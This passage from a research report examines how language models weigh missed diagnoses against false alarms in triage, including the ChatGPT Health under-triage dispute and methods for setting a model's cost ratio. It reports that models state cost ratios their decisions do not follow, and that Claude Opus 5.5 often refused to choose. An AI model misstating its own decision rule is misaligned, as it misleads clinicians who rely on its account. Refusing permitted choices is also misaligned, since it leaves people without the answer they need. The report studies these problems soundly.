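The diagnosis study also let models defer, which adds a third penalty. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false positive, 3 for a false negative and 0.5 for a deferral. Deferring then has the lowest expected penalty when the probability of disease is between 16.7% and 50%. If the penalty for deferring is only 0.05, that range widens to between 1.7% and 95%, and the model rarely answers.

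### Costs inferred from decisions and costs the models stated

In the diagnosis study, Yamin and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 at its high and minimal reasoning settings. All three models now have newer successors. The four tasks were to diagnose structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. For each patient, a model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

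The researchers inferred each model's costs from its decisions. They also asked the model directly for the relative costs of a false positive, a false negative and a deferral, first for the task in general and then for particular patients. The table shows how often a model's decision matched the one implied by each set of costs and the probability the model had stated.

| Model | Costs inferred from decisions | Costs stated for the task | Costs stated for the patient |
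|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 24.2% | 28.0% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 58.0% | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1% | 41.2% | 32.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 54.8% | 60.4% |

The inferred costs had an advantage because the researchers had fitted them to the same decisions, but the stated costs still did badly. At minimal reasoning, GPT-5's stated costs matched fewer decisions than picking one of the three options at random, which would match about a third. Llama is the exception. Its stated costs for individual patients did almost as well as its inferred ones, mostly because no single set of costs described its decisions well.

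High agreement between a model's choices and its inferred costs can also reveal little about how it weighs different errors. In some of the tests, models deferred almost every time, which a deferral cost near zero explains perfectly. On the diabetes task, GPT-5 at minimal reasoning matched its inferred costs in 98.6% of cases and its stated costs in none. A model that always deferred while stating a high cost for deferral would produce this pattern, and its choices would show very little about how it weighs a missed case of diabetes against a false alarm. Anyone using the procedure should therefore report how often the model chose each option and also make it choose between the two diagnoses, as the study's prompt did.

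The triage study found closer agreement, with decisions generally matching the inferred ratio in 80% to 100% of cases across 18 model configurations and several sets of instructions. Those models were mostly newer, but the test was also easier to pass, because the models could only answer yes or no and a random answer would be right half the time.

### Why asking the model is a poor test

Asking a model how much worse a missed diagnosis is than a false alarm would be much quicker, but in the diagnosis study all the models tended to state a higher ratio than their decisions implied. Suppose a model states a ratio of 10:1 but decides as though it were 3:1. A hospital that believed the stated ratio would expect referrals to start at a 9% chance of an emergency, when they would start at 25%. Patients between those two figures would stay at home, though nobody had decided that they should.

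The result is a little less surprising given the question the researchers asked. They asked the model what the relative costs "should be" in a system it was helping to design, not which costs it used itself. A doctor could sincerely answer 10:1 to that question and still practise at 3:1. Different wording might bring the ratio a model states closer to the one it uses. But a model's statement about costs and its decision about a patient are separate pieces of text, and they may not agree. People have the same problem, as Smulowitz and colleagues found with emergency clinicians.

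### Errors in the stated probabilities

The cost ratio is inferred from the model's stated probabilities, so if those are partly random, the ratio might merely reflect that randomness. Yamin and colleagues tested this by adding random errors that changed the probabilities by about 10% on average, then refitting the costs. The typical cost ratio changed by no more than 2.5%.

The added errors were smaller than the models' real variation, since repeated answers to the same question typically differed by 9 to 11 percentage points. A second check is therefore more reassuring. It used the average of five answers for each probability, and the ratios typically changed by less than 2%. In a third check, the question asking for the probability also mentioned the costs. This made little difference to most models' ratios but a larger one to Llama's, which is another reason not to put much weight on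 Llama's figures.

None of these checks would detect a consistent bias. Suppose a model refers patients when it puts their chance of an emergency above 30%, but only 10% of the patients it puts at 30% turn out to have one. The model's stated probabilities imply a ratio of 2.3:1, but near the threshold it accepts nine unnecessary referrals for each emergency it catches, a ratio of 9:1. This difference can matter, since most configurations in the triage study gave poorly calibrated probabilities. A hospital should compare the 9:1 figure with the ratio it has chosen, because that figure describes what happens to patients. Calculating it requires cases with known outcomes. The 2.3:1 figure still helps determine whether the model's probabilities or its weighing of the errors needs correcting.

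### Whether general risk tests carry over

A single test of a model's risk attitude could save the work of measuring a ratio for every task, if it predicted the model's behaviour in triage, tutoring and everything else. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, July 2026) offers the best evidence that one might. The study tested six models and 100 people on the same three tasks. In the first, participants steered a drone across a grid in a wind they couldn't see. In the triage task, they watched a simulated patient's vital signs change and assigned a level of urgency. In the investment task, they divided money among assets of low, medium and high volatility.

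Participants also rated the danger in each trial from 0 to 100. The researchers sorted the decisions into five categories, from most cautious to most aggressive, and fitted a curve showing how each participant's decisions changed as the danger rating rose. A model counts as more cautious than another if its decisions are more cautious on average across the full range of ratings. The table ranks the models from 1 (most cautious) to 6 (most aggressive).

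| Model | Triage | Investment | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Qwen3 Max | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 6 | 5 |

The triage and investment rankings are identical. Across all six models, the drone ranking agrees only weakly with the other two, and that agreement could easily be chance. Without Grok 4, all three rankings are the same. Chance is an unlikely explanation for this match, although leaving out a result after seeing it usually deserves suspicion. If the rankings were random, the probability that at least five of the six models would fall in the same order on all three tasks would be less than 1 in 2,000.

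The exception still matters when choosing a model, because a hospital that had tested Grok 4 only on the drone task would have considered it the most reckless of the six, when it was the most cautious at triage. Grok 4's inconsistency on the drone task was a possible warning sign. Its decisions at similar danger ratings fell into the same category only 78% of the time, compared with 89% or more for the other models. In triage the figure was 66%, so Grok 4's rank there is also less certain than it appears in the table.

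A hospital could not set its threshold from a ranking of models, even a stable one. The ranking could show that GPT-5.2 is bolder than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but both might be too cautious for a crowded department or too bold for a remote clinic. The results can't be converted into cost ratios either, because a danger rating is not a probability. A rating of 70 could mean a likely minor injury or an unlikely death, so it may already include the judgement about harm that the cost ratio is meant to measure. On the drone task, participants also gave the rating after the flight, when a few collisions could have made the same wind seem more dangerous.

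A model's caution also rose more sharply with its danger rating in some tasks than in others. The models differed from one another less than the people did, so a hospital looking for an unusually bold or cautious adviser would have had less choice among these six models than among a hundred people.

*Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found similar stability within a single task by having six models play thousands of hands of Texas Hold'em. Against copies of themselves, the three most cautious models, from Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek, chose to enter roughly 18% to 23% of hands, while GPT-5.4 entered about 45%. Most models kept their style when they played against the others. But when the forced bets were raised to 20 times their original size, Claude Sonnet 4.6 became much more cautious and Gemini 3.1 Pro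 hardly changed. A model's play at small stakes therefore doesn't show how it will respond to larger ones. Entering more hands may also reflect skill or overconfidence as much as a taste for risk, since the study did not compare the models' bets with their estimates of winning.

The companies' models rank differently for caution in the two studies. OpenAI's model was at or near the aggressive end in both, but Google's was in the middle in one and the most cautious in the other. The studies used different tasks and different model versions, so it isn't clear which explains the change. Either way, knowing which company made a model doesn't reliably predict how cautious it will be.

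### Lotteries and expected values

Many tests of risk attitude use lotteries instead, with the odds and prizes stated. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave such choices to 20 models and 360 people, and found that the models fell into two groups, neither of which chose much like people. "Reasoning" models, such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, nearly always chose the option with the higher average payoff. Their choices changed little with the order of the options or with whether the outcomes were described as gains or losses. "Conversational" models, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were much more sensitive to both. They also chose differently when they had to explain their choices, and when they saw a list of past results instead of stated odds. Comparisons between versions of the same open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning accounts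 for most of the difference between the groups.

Ge and colleagues also fitted formulas for risk preference to the choices. One formula gave the human participants a score of 0.04 on a scale where 1 is neutral, which would make them extremely risk-averse. Another, which fitted about equally well, gave the same people a score of 0.87. The scores differed because the formulas attributed the same choices to different mixes of risk aversion and inconsistency. The researchers advise against reading the fitted values as precise estimates.

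The newest test suggests why reasoning models look so stable. In November 2026, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure number of tokens. The sure amount at which a model switches away from the gamble measures its risk aversion, and a model that cares only about averages switches at about ten. GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash switched at almost the same point however the researchers worded or arranged the question. Claude Opus 5 was less steady. Its switching point moved by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw all the sure amounts together or one at a time. (One sentence in the paper calls Opus 5 the most stable of the four, but the figures show the reverse.)

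Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that the steady models are just calculating the average payoff. That calculation gives the same answer however the question is phrased, so the models' stability need not reflect any attitude to risk. Consistent with this, older OpenAI models came closer to risk-neutral when they could see all the options at once or write out their reasoning, both of which make the calculation easier.

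The models' risk tolerance also shifted when the researchers changed the decision itself. As the average payoff rose from $10 to $10 million, GPT-5.6 Sol went from neutral to giving up about 8% of the payoff for certainty, and Claude Sonnet 5 went from giving up about 10% to 24%. Opus 5 and Kimi K3 were clearly more cautious when choosing for a person than for themselves, while GPT-5.6 Sol showed no difference. In 13 more realistic scenarios, including a medical and an educational one, most models stayed close to neutral. But Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were strongly risk-averse when managing a teachers' pension fund.

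Lotteries don't test how much a model thinks each outcome matters, which is the judgement a hospital needs to measure. The prizes are given, so a model can multiply and add without making that judgement. A patient's description doesn't include how bad a missed stroke would be, so the model has to supply that value itself. Two models could both be perfectly risk-neutral in lotteries over tokens, while one weighs a missed stroke at 2:1 and the other at 50:1.

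Mikaelson and colleagues found a similar contrast among their own scenarios. When a scenario stated a definite consequence of a bad outcome, such as the closure of a bridge, rewording the question barely changed the risk-averse models' choices. When the scenario gave only a quantity, such as revenue or the number of trips, and left open whether anything else mattered, rewording changed them several times as much. A triage question that doesn't mention costs resembles the second kind of scenario, so its default ratio may be sensitive to wording even in a model whose choices between lotteries are very stable.

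### Whether there is a stable attitude to measure

Some of this evidence could support the more sceptical view that models have no attitude to risk and only respond to particular prompts. Wang and colleagues found that prompts readily shift the measured preferences of small open models. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) reports that two older OpenAI models showed different risk attitudes in English and Chinese when simulating survey respondents. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, found that models made sensible choices for different kinds of people in simple situations but did worse in more complex economic ones.

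The sceptical view is right about general attitudes, at least as a basis for decisions, because no test described here would let a hospital predict a model's triage threshold from its behaviour with drones, poker or lotteries. But that is a high standard, and the clinicians in the study by Smulowitz and colleagues didn't meet it either, since they weren't consistent from one complaint to another.

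A model's trade-off can still be measured for one task and one prompt. Under those conditions, a single ratio explained most of a model's decisions in both studies by Yamin and colleagues, and nearly all of them in some configurations. A hospital needs to know which patients the system will send home, whether or not the ratio reflects something like a personality. For that, the ratio only has to hold under the conditions in which the hospital will use the system. A new model version changes those conditions. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, was more risk-averse than Opus 5 and often refused to choose.

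A hospital can best check whether a ratio is stable enough by measuring it several times, with the options reordered, the question reworded and, where patients use more than one language, the cases translated. If the results range from 8:1 to 12:1, the threshold is between about 8% and 11%, and the choice of wording will affect few patients. If they range from 2:1 to 20:1, the threshold could be anywhere from 5% to 33%. An average would not describe how the model actually behaves, and the hospital should not rely on the default at all.

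## The dispute over ChatGPT Health and missed emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT for health questions, on 7 January 2026. In February, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York reported in *Nature Medicine* that it had under-triaged 52% of the emergencies in their test. Two other groups have since re-examined the same cases. One argues that the figure depends heavily on the test's format, and the other that the product's main fault was how it weighed missed emergencies against false alarms, not a lack of medical knowledge. All three groups published their data, so outsiders can check how much of the under-triage each explanation accounts for.

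### The original test

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, wrote two versions of each of 30 medical scenarios. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added measurements such as blood tests and vital signs. Each of the resulting 60 vignettes (short written cases) had 16 variants, which differed in whether the patient was Black or white, whether the patient was a man or a woman, whether there was an obstacle to getting care, and whether a friend or relative played the symptoms down. The researchers gave all 960 prompts to ChatGPT Health between 9 and 11 January, and it had to choose one of four levels of urgency for each. Three physicians had already set the correct levels using published guidelines. For half the vignettes, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The table shows the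 results for the other half.

| Correct advice | Answers | Correct | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor in the next few weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

ChatGPT Health apparently had a low threshold for recommending a doctor and a high one for recommending an emergency department. That would explain why it seems too cautious with mild illness and not cautious enough with serious illness. A single weighting of missed illness against false alarms would not produce both errors, but a four-level triage scale has three thresholds, which can differ. Of the roughly 50 patients the product sent to the emergency department unnecessarily, nearly all did need to see a doctor fairly soon. It sent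 hardly any of the over-triaged patients with mild illness there.

In all 33 missed emergencies, ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. One involved a 36-year-old with asthma who had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times. The patient's blood oxygen was low, and their breathing test result was about 60% of their best. Their carbon dioxide was slightly raised, which can be an early sign that breathing is failing. In one variant, the product called the condition "unstable" and in need of prompt treatment, but still didn't recommend the emergency department.

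That answer, and the explanation the model wrote for it, could come from either kind of fault. The model may have shown poor medical judgement by giving an emergency a low probability because the patient could still speak in full sentences. Or it may have given an emergency a fairly high probability but made a poor trade-off by requiring near certainty before sending anyone to hospital.

Ramaswamy and colleagues favoured the first reading in their reply to the journal's reviewers. They suggested that the model recognises emergencies with classic symptoms but fails when the danger comes from how the illness will progress. Their other emergency case was a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes who had diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. The product correctly identified early or mild ketoacidosis but still advised waiting to see a doctor, and the researchers concluded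 that it was confusing ketoacidosis with ordinary high blood sugar.

Another oddity in the ketoacidosis results is that the product sent the patient to the emergency department in all 16 variants that gave only the symptoms, but failed to do so in five that included blood tests confirming the condition. A fixed threshold can't explain this if the tests raised the model's estimate of the danger, as they should have. Either some reassuring test values lowered the estimate, which is a fault of judgement, or the threshold was unstable.

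### Friends and relatives who play symptoms down

The study's most striking statistic on outside influence is an odds ratio of 11.7 (uncertainty range 3.7 to 36.6) for a friend or relative minimising the symptoms. It applies to the vignettes with two acceptable levels. In those vignettes, the share of answers that differed from the product's baseline answer rose from 3.3% without the remark to 13.3% with it, which is a large relative increase but only ten percentage points in absolute terms.

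The remark also didn't push the advice consistently in one direction. Of the 40 answers that changed, 21 became less urgent and 19 became more urgent, though eight of the 40 changed without any such remark. Among vignettes with one correct triage level where the patient needed a doctor within 48 hours, the under-triage rate was 13.4% with the remark and 17.9% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The remark clearly made borderline advice less stable, but there is little evidence that it made this product miss more clear emergencies.

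### Four vignettes and two illnesses

Only four of the 60 vignettes had the emergency department as the single correct answer. They were the asthma case and the ketoacidosis case, each with and without measurements. Each of the four had 16 variants, which produced the 64 answers behind the 52% miss rate. One of the journal's reviewers pointed out that the variations mostly made little difference to the advice. The 64 answers are therefore more like repeated answers about two patients than a sample of 64 emergencies. The asthma case accounts for 28 of the 33 misses, and without it the miss rate would be 5 in 32, or 16%.

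After the same reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, Ramaswamy and colleagues added four textbook ones: stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. The product sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 answers, but the researchers ran this test on 27 January, and OpenAI may have changed the model by then. Counting these, the product missed the emergency in 33 of 192 answers, or 17%.

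The share of real emergencies the product would miss depends on how many of them are subtle, so neither 52% nor 17% estimates it. If one emergency in ten were as subtle as the original cases and the rest were as clear as a textbook stroke, the same results would imply a miss rate of about 5%. If half were subtle, it would be 26%. OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) quotes Girish Nadkarni, one of the Mount Sinai researchers, as saying that the product got textbook emergencies right. He saw the problem in complicated cases where the product had to judge how long the patient could wait.

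Doctors may also disagree about the asthma patient. The three original physicians agreed closely across the set of cases, and guidelines supported their judgment. A physician who reviewed answers for the second group of researchers did not think that the emergency department was the only defensible advice. One dissenting opinion doesn't overturn the label, but if seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours were also acceptable for that patient, 28 of the 33 misses would no longer count as misses.

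### The objection about format

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, object that nobody consults a chatbot with a prompt like the study's. The prompt required a single letter from A to D and a confidence score, told the model to rely only on the message, and ruled out clarifying questions.

Their first experiment, which used their own cases, suggested that requiring models to answer with a letter could cause failures. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care for an asthma patient in 4 of 25 answers when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. Gemini 3.1 Pro's count rose from 0 to 25. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care every time in both formats.

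They then tested six models on the original 60 vignettes, in the plainest of the 16 variants: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, the same two Claude models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This time the result was the opposite. The table shows how often the models failed to recommend the emergency department for the four emergency vignettes, beside the original results for ChatGPT Health. Two language models graded the free-text answers, and the table gives a range where they disagreed.

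| Vignette | ChatGPT Health, original format, all variants | Six models, original format | Six models, patient's wording, free text | Six models, patient's wording, one letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, with measurements | 13 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 4–5 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, with measurements | 5 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
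| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 6–9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| All four | 52% | 17% | 50% | 21% |

Graders scored every miss behind the 50% for free text as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, but the answers were usually more urgent than that. For the ketoacidosis patient without measurements, a typical answer was to check glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The scale has no level for "today", so the graders chose the less urgent level. When the models had to reply to the same message with a letter, they always chose the emergency department for this patient.

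Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the format's effect on the models' advice from its effect on how that advice was scored, because each format produced new answers. A patient might also read "be seen today" and stop before the part about the emergency department.

These results do show that the 52% can't be treated as the rate at which AI systems in general miss emergencies. Six models scored far better under the original instructions, and a change of format could bring the same six close to 52%. A comparison of two products may therefore be meaningless unless both are tested in the same format.

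These experiments don't show that ChatGPT Health's advice was sound. On the original vignettes, requiring a letter answer made the six models look safer, so the requirement is a doubtful explanation for the product's misses. It may still have affected GPT-5-mini, the model the product reportedly uses, as it did GPT-5.2 in the first experiment. The product's errors on the asthma vignette with measurements are harder to attribute to the instructions. Under the original instructions, the six models got that vignette right all 12 times, while the product got it wrong in 13 of 16 variants, including the plain one given to the six models. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test the product because OpenAI did not offer it in Australia.

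The 17% and the 52% are also not directly comparable, because the first comes from one variant of each vignette and the second from 16. On the plain variant alone, the product missed one of the four emergencies, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues use this 25% as the fairer comparison with the 17%. But the 25% makes the product look better than it should, because the plain variant is the only one of the 16 in which the product sent the asthma patient described without measurements to the emergency department.

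The other models might have done worse on the remaining variants too. In a side experiment, the researchers tested two models on all 16 variants of the two symptoms-only emergencies. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time, but Claude Opus did not recommend it in nine of the asthma variants and seven of the ketoacidosis variants, particularly when a friend or relative had played down the symptoms.

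### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI mainly objects that the study did not let the product hold a conversation. A spokesperson told Medical Economics that the company welcomed the research, but that the chatbot is built for exchanges in which patients answer follow-up questions, not for a single recommendation from a single prompt. The spokesperson also said that access was limited at the time. Kucharski reports in *Benchmark bickering* that a member of OpenAI's health team similarly criticized the study's use of a single multiple-choice answer in a post on X. Healthcare Brew (2026) reported that OpenAI had also said at the launch that the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment", but a disclaimer is unlikely to stop people from asking it whether to go to hospital.

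Reviewers had raised the point about open-ended answers before publication, and Ramaswamy and colleagues added it to the paper's limitations. They also argued that the product would be unlikely to do better with real patients, whose accounts are less complete and organised than the test cases. That is plausible but untested, and a patient who leaves something out can still supply it when asked. Of the free-text answers that Fraile Navarro and colleagues collected, 37% included at least one question for the patient and 60% gave advice that depended on information the model didn't yet have. A test that ends there doesn't measure the advice the model would give after the patient replied.

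However, conversation doesn't always help. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes an Oxford study of older models, including GPT-4o. The models identified the right course of action in more than 56% of cases when researchers gave them the full scenario, but in about 44% when members of the public described the same scenarios in conversation. OpenAI responded that it has since corrected some of the problems, according to OPB.

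Newer models can still make severe triage errors in conversation. *ELICITED* (August 2026) tested triage through interactive conversations and counted an error as severe when a model put a patient from the two most urgent of five levels into the two least urgent. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 both made such errors, but they reported lower confidence when they did, which could serve as a warning. ChatGPT Health's confidence scores gave no useful warning of its mistakes once Ramaswamy and colleagues adjusted for vignette difficulty. OpenAI's objection is a good reason to test the product in conversation, but it is not evidence that the product would have passed.

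### Judgement or trade-off

Yamin and colleagues tested whether the model inside the product could tell emergencies from other cases, which the product's answers don't show. In July 2026 they gave the same vignettes to GPT-5-mini and five other models, asking separately for a probability and a decision. For the main analysis, they reduced the four levels to two, emergency department now or not. They excluded the 384 answers to vignettes for which the original physicians had accepted either an emergency visit or a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, leaving 64 emergencies and 512 non-emergencies.

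With reasoning set to high, GPT-5-mini and three of the other models ranked these cases very well, with AUROCs of at least 0.95. ChatGPT Health had caught about 48% of the emergencies and raised false alarms for about 10% of the non-emergencies. When given no instructions about priorities, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5 caught between 94% and 100% of the emergencies and raised false alarms for 12% to 28% of the non-emergencies.

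At these rates, among 1,000 patients of whom 20 have an emergency, the product would catch about 10 emergencies and send 98 other patients to hospital unnecessarily. The other three models would catch 19 or 20 and send between 118 and 274 unnecessarily. Each extra emergency caught would therefore come with between 2 and 19 extra false alarms, depending on the model. A hospital that considers a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm would prefer any of the three to the product.

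The researchers then told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral. They report that the share of emergencies caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. It is unclear from the paper whether this is a relative rise from the product's 48%, to about 72%, or a rise of 50 percentage points, to about 98%. Yamin and colleagues conclude that much of the under-triage came from an unstated preference for avoiding unnecessary referrals, and less of it from an inability to recognise emergencies. If so, adding a sentence to the product's instructions could fix part of the problem.

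GPT-5-mini's ranking counts against the idea that it simply lacked the medical knowledge, but a high threshold can't account for all of the product's misses. The product caught 48% of emergencies at a 10% false alarm rate. If it had ranked patients by risk and applied one threshold, the ROC curve through that point could have an AUROC of at most about 0.95, and only if every missed emergency ranked above all the remaining non-emergencies. A curve made of two straight lines meeting at that point would have an AUROC of 0.69. The product was therefore very probably doing worse than the model inside it could have done at the same false alarm rate. Yamin and colleagues also say this, and suggest that the product may not have followed any single consistent trade-off.

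The improvement from stating a ratio supports the same conclusion. Lowering a threshold normally catches more emergencies but also raises more false alarms. When catches rise and false alarms don't, at least part of the gain probably comes from more consistent decisions, although with so few distinct cases, the extra ones flagged by a lower threshold could all happen to be emergencies.

One of the product's failures looks like a clear case of poor discrimination. ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a banner with a crisis line to people at risk of suicide. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that, for one patient, the banner appeared in all 16 variants without blood test results and in none of the 16 with normal results, though normal blood tests don't make suicide less likely. Across seven such scenarios, the banner appeared more reliably for some lower-risk patients than for higher-risk ones.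 A lower threshold would show the banner to more people, but the product would still rank some lower-risk patients above higher-risk ones.

### The default ratios of 18 configurations

Yamin and colleagues also estimated default trade-offs for six models, each at three reasoning settings: GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic, and the Flash and Pro versions of DeepSeek V4. The paper plots the 18 ratios instead of listing them, and describes them as "moderate to strong safety weighting". This means that every model, at every setting, treated a missed emergency as worse than an unnecessary referral.

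This is hard to reconcile with the product's apparent strong aversion to unnecessary referrals, because one of the six models is GPT-5-mini, which the product probably uses. The product's published answers resembled those of GPT-5-mini at medium and high reasoning more than those of any other configuration. OpenAI's hidden instructions may have made the product less likely to recommend hospital. The question also differed, since the product could choose a middle option, seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, while the models in the reanalysis could only answer yes or no.

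Alternatively, GPT-5-mini may understate the danger. A model that refers patients only when it puts the chance of an emergency above 15% has a ratio of nearly 6:1, which looks cautious, but it will still send home a patient with a real emergency if it puts that chance at 10%. Whatever the explanation, a hospital has to measure the product itself to learn its trade-off, because measuring the underlying model won't reveal it.

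### What remains uncertain

Nobody can settle the dispute by repeating the test, because the version of ChatGPT Health that Ramaswamy and colleagues studied is no longer publicly available and OpenAI has not disclosed its instructions or safeguards. Yamin and colleagues therefore compared that version's answers with new answers from a similar model.

Their main analysis also has the same weakness as the original. Its 64 emergencies come from the same four vignettes about asthma and ketoacidosis, and its 512 non-emergencies come from 32 others. An AUROC of 0.95 or more means the models ranked two illnesses above most of a small set of milder ones. Leaving out the vignettes on which physicians accepted two levels made the ranking easier, because those cases were closest to the line between emergencies and non-emergencies.

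A second analysis put them back and added the textbook emergencies and some further psychiatric cases, bringing the total to 1,248. AUROCs for the four models fell to between 0.88 and 0.94, which is still good. Telling GPT-5-mini to use a ratio of 5:1 or 10:1 raised the share of emergencies it caught by roughly 30% and slightly increased unnecessary referrals. This is broader evidence that the model can respond to a stated priority. But the analysis counts every borderline patient as an emergency, so it treats advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours as a miss even where the original physicians considered it acceptable. It doesn't show how many of the extra referrals the patients needed.

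OpenAI has since renamed the product "Health in ChatGPT", moved it into the main ChatGPT service and begun offering it to all eligible adults in the United States, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s broader ‘Health in ChatGPT’ rollout tests consumer trust in AI*. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026, did substantially better than GPT-5.3 Instant on a combined set of health evaluations. These assess appropriate escalation along with accuracy, communication and completeness, so the combined score can rise while the number of missed emergencies stays the same. The improvement therefore doesn't rebut the February study. The July test by Xiao and colleagues is more direct evidence. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% of their high-risk questions about breathing problems, though they used the general service and different cases.

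The pattern in the asthma answers also appears in answers to psychiatric emergencies. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found that the chatbots under-triaged these emergencies in 23 of 415 answers (5.5%, with an uncertainty range of 1.8% to 15.9%). In those 23 answers, the chatbots often recognised that the patient had deteriorated severely, but recommended urgent instead of emergency care because there was no active suicidal intent or violence. ChatGPT Health had likewise noted the asthma patient's failing breathing, then pointed out that the patient could still speak in full sentences. Asking the chatbots to estimate the probability of danger in each of the 23 cases would help to show whether they underestimated the danger or accepted too much of it.

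## Changing a model's trade-off by instruction, threshold or training

A hospital that wants a ratio of 10:1 but measures its model at 4:1 can correct the difference by writing the ratio into the model's instructions. It can also ask the model only for a probability and have ordinary software compare that with a cut-off. A third option is to change the model by training it or altering its internal activity.

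| Route | What it requires | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| State the ratio in the prompt | Control of the instructions, and a model that follows them | Conversations, and products that give only advice |
| Apply a cut-off outside the model | Software around the model, and a sample of reviewed local cases | A yes-or-no decision that comes up many times in the same form |
| Train the model | An open model or a company's fine-tuning service, plus examples | Small models on an institution's own computers, and requests whose costs vary |

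Someone who types symptoms into a public chatbot can change its trade-off only by instruction. A hospital that builds its own system can usually also set a threshold, which is probably the method to try first for routine referrals or calls to students.

### Stating the ratio in words

An instruction to "be cautious" doesn't specify a ratio for the trade-off, and its effect varies between models. Wang and colleagues gave their six small open models the same 13-question test of financial risk tolerance with prompts in a cautious or a risk-taking tone. Every model's score moved in the intended direction, but the cautious tone lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 25.6 (average) to 14.7 (low) and that of a mathematical version of Qwen 2.5 only from 27.8 to 25.0 (still average). A hospital that used such a prompt wouldn't know whether it had changed its model's risk tolerance a lot or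 a little. Atkinson's prompt for student advising had the same weakness, and the model went from intervening too often to intervening too rarely.

In the July triage study, Yamin and colleagues used a much more exact prompt. They assigned a cost of 10 to a missed emergency and 1 to an unnecessary visit, then asked the model to choose the decision with the lowest expected cost. They tried seven ratios, from 1:100 to 100:1, and for each one inferred from the model's decisions which ratio it had followed.

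| Models | Response to the stated ratio |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Followed it closely, even with minimal reasoning |
| GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek V4, with reasoning | Followed it closely over most of the range |
| GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek V4, with little or no reasoning | Barely moved |
| Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5, at every reasoning setting | Moved the right way but too little, especially at extreme ratios |

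The researchers describe their wording as ordinary language, but their printed prompt is closer to a small table of costs, so looser phrasing may work less well. A hospital writing its own version should name both mistakes, say what each does to the patient, and give the costs as numbers. Telling the models to refer anyone with at least a 9% chance of an emergency, instead of stating costs, produced similar results.

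The configurations that barely moved stayed cautious whatever ratio was in the prompt. A test at a single ratio can miss this. If a hospital asks for 10:1 and measures 10:1, the model may have followed the instruction, or it may have behaved that way all along. Asking for 1:1 as well would show which is true, which matters to a department that plans to raise its threshold when it is full.

If a model adjusts too little to the ratio in its prompt, a hospital can compensate by writing a higher ratio than it wants. Suppose a model told to use 10:1 behaves as though the ratio were 6:1, and reaches 10:1 only when told to use 25:1. Writing 25:1 then produces the right referrals, but the prompt no longer reflects the hospital's values. If the vendor releases a version that follows instructions more faithfully, it will apply 25:1 literally and refer patients with a 4% chance of an emergency.

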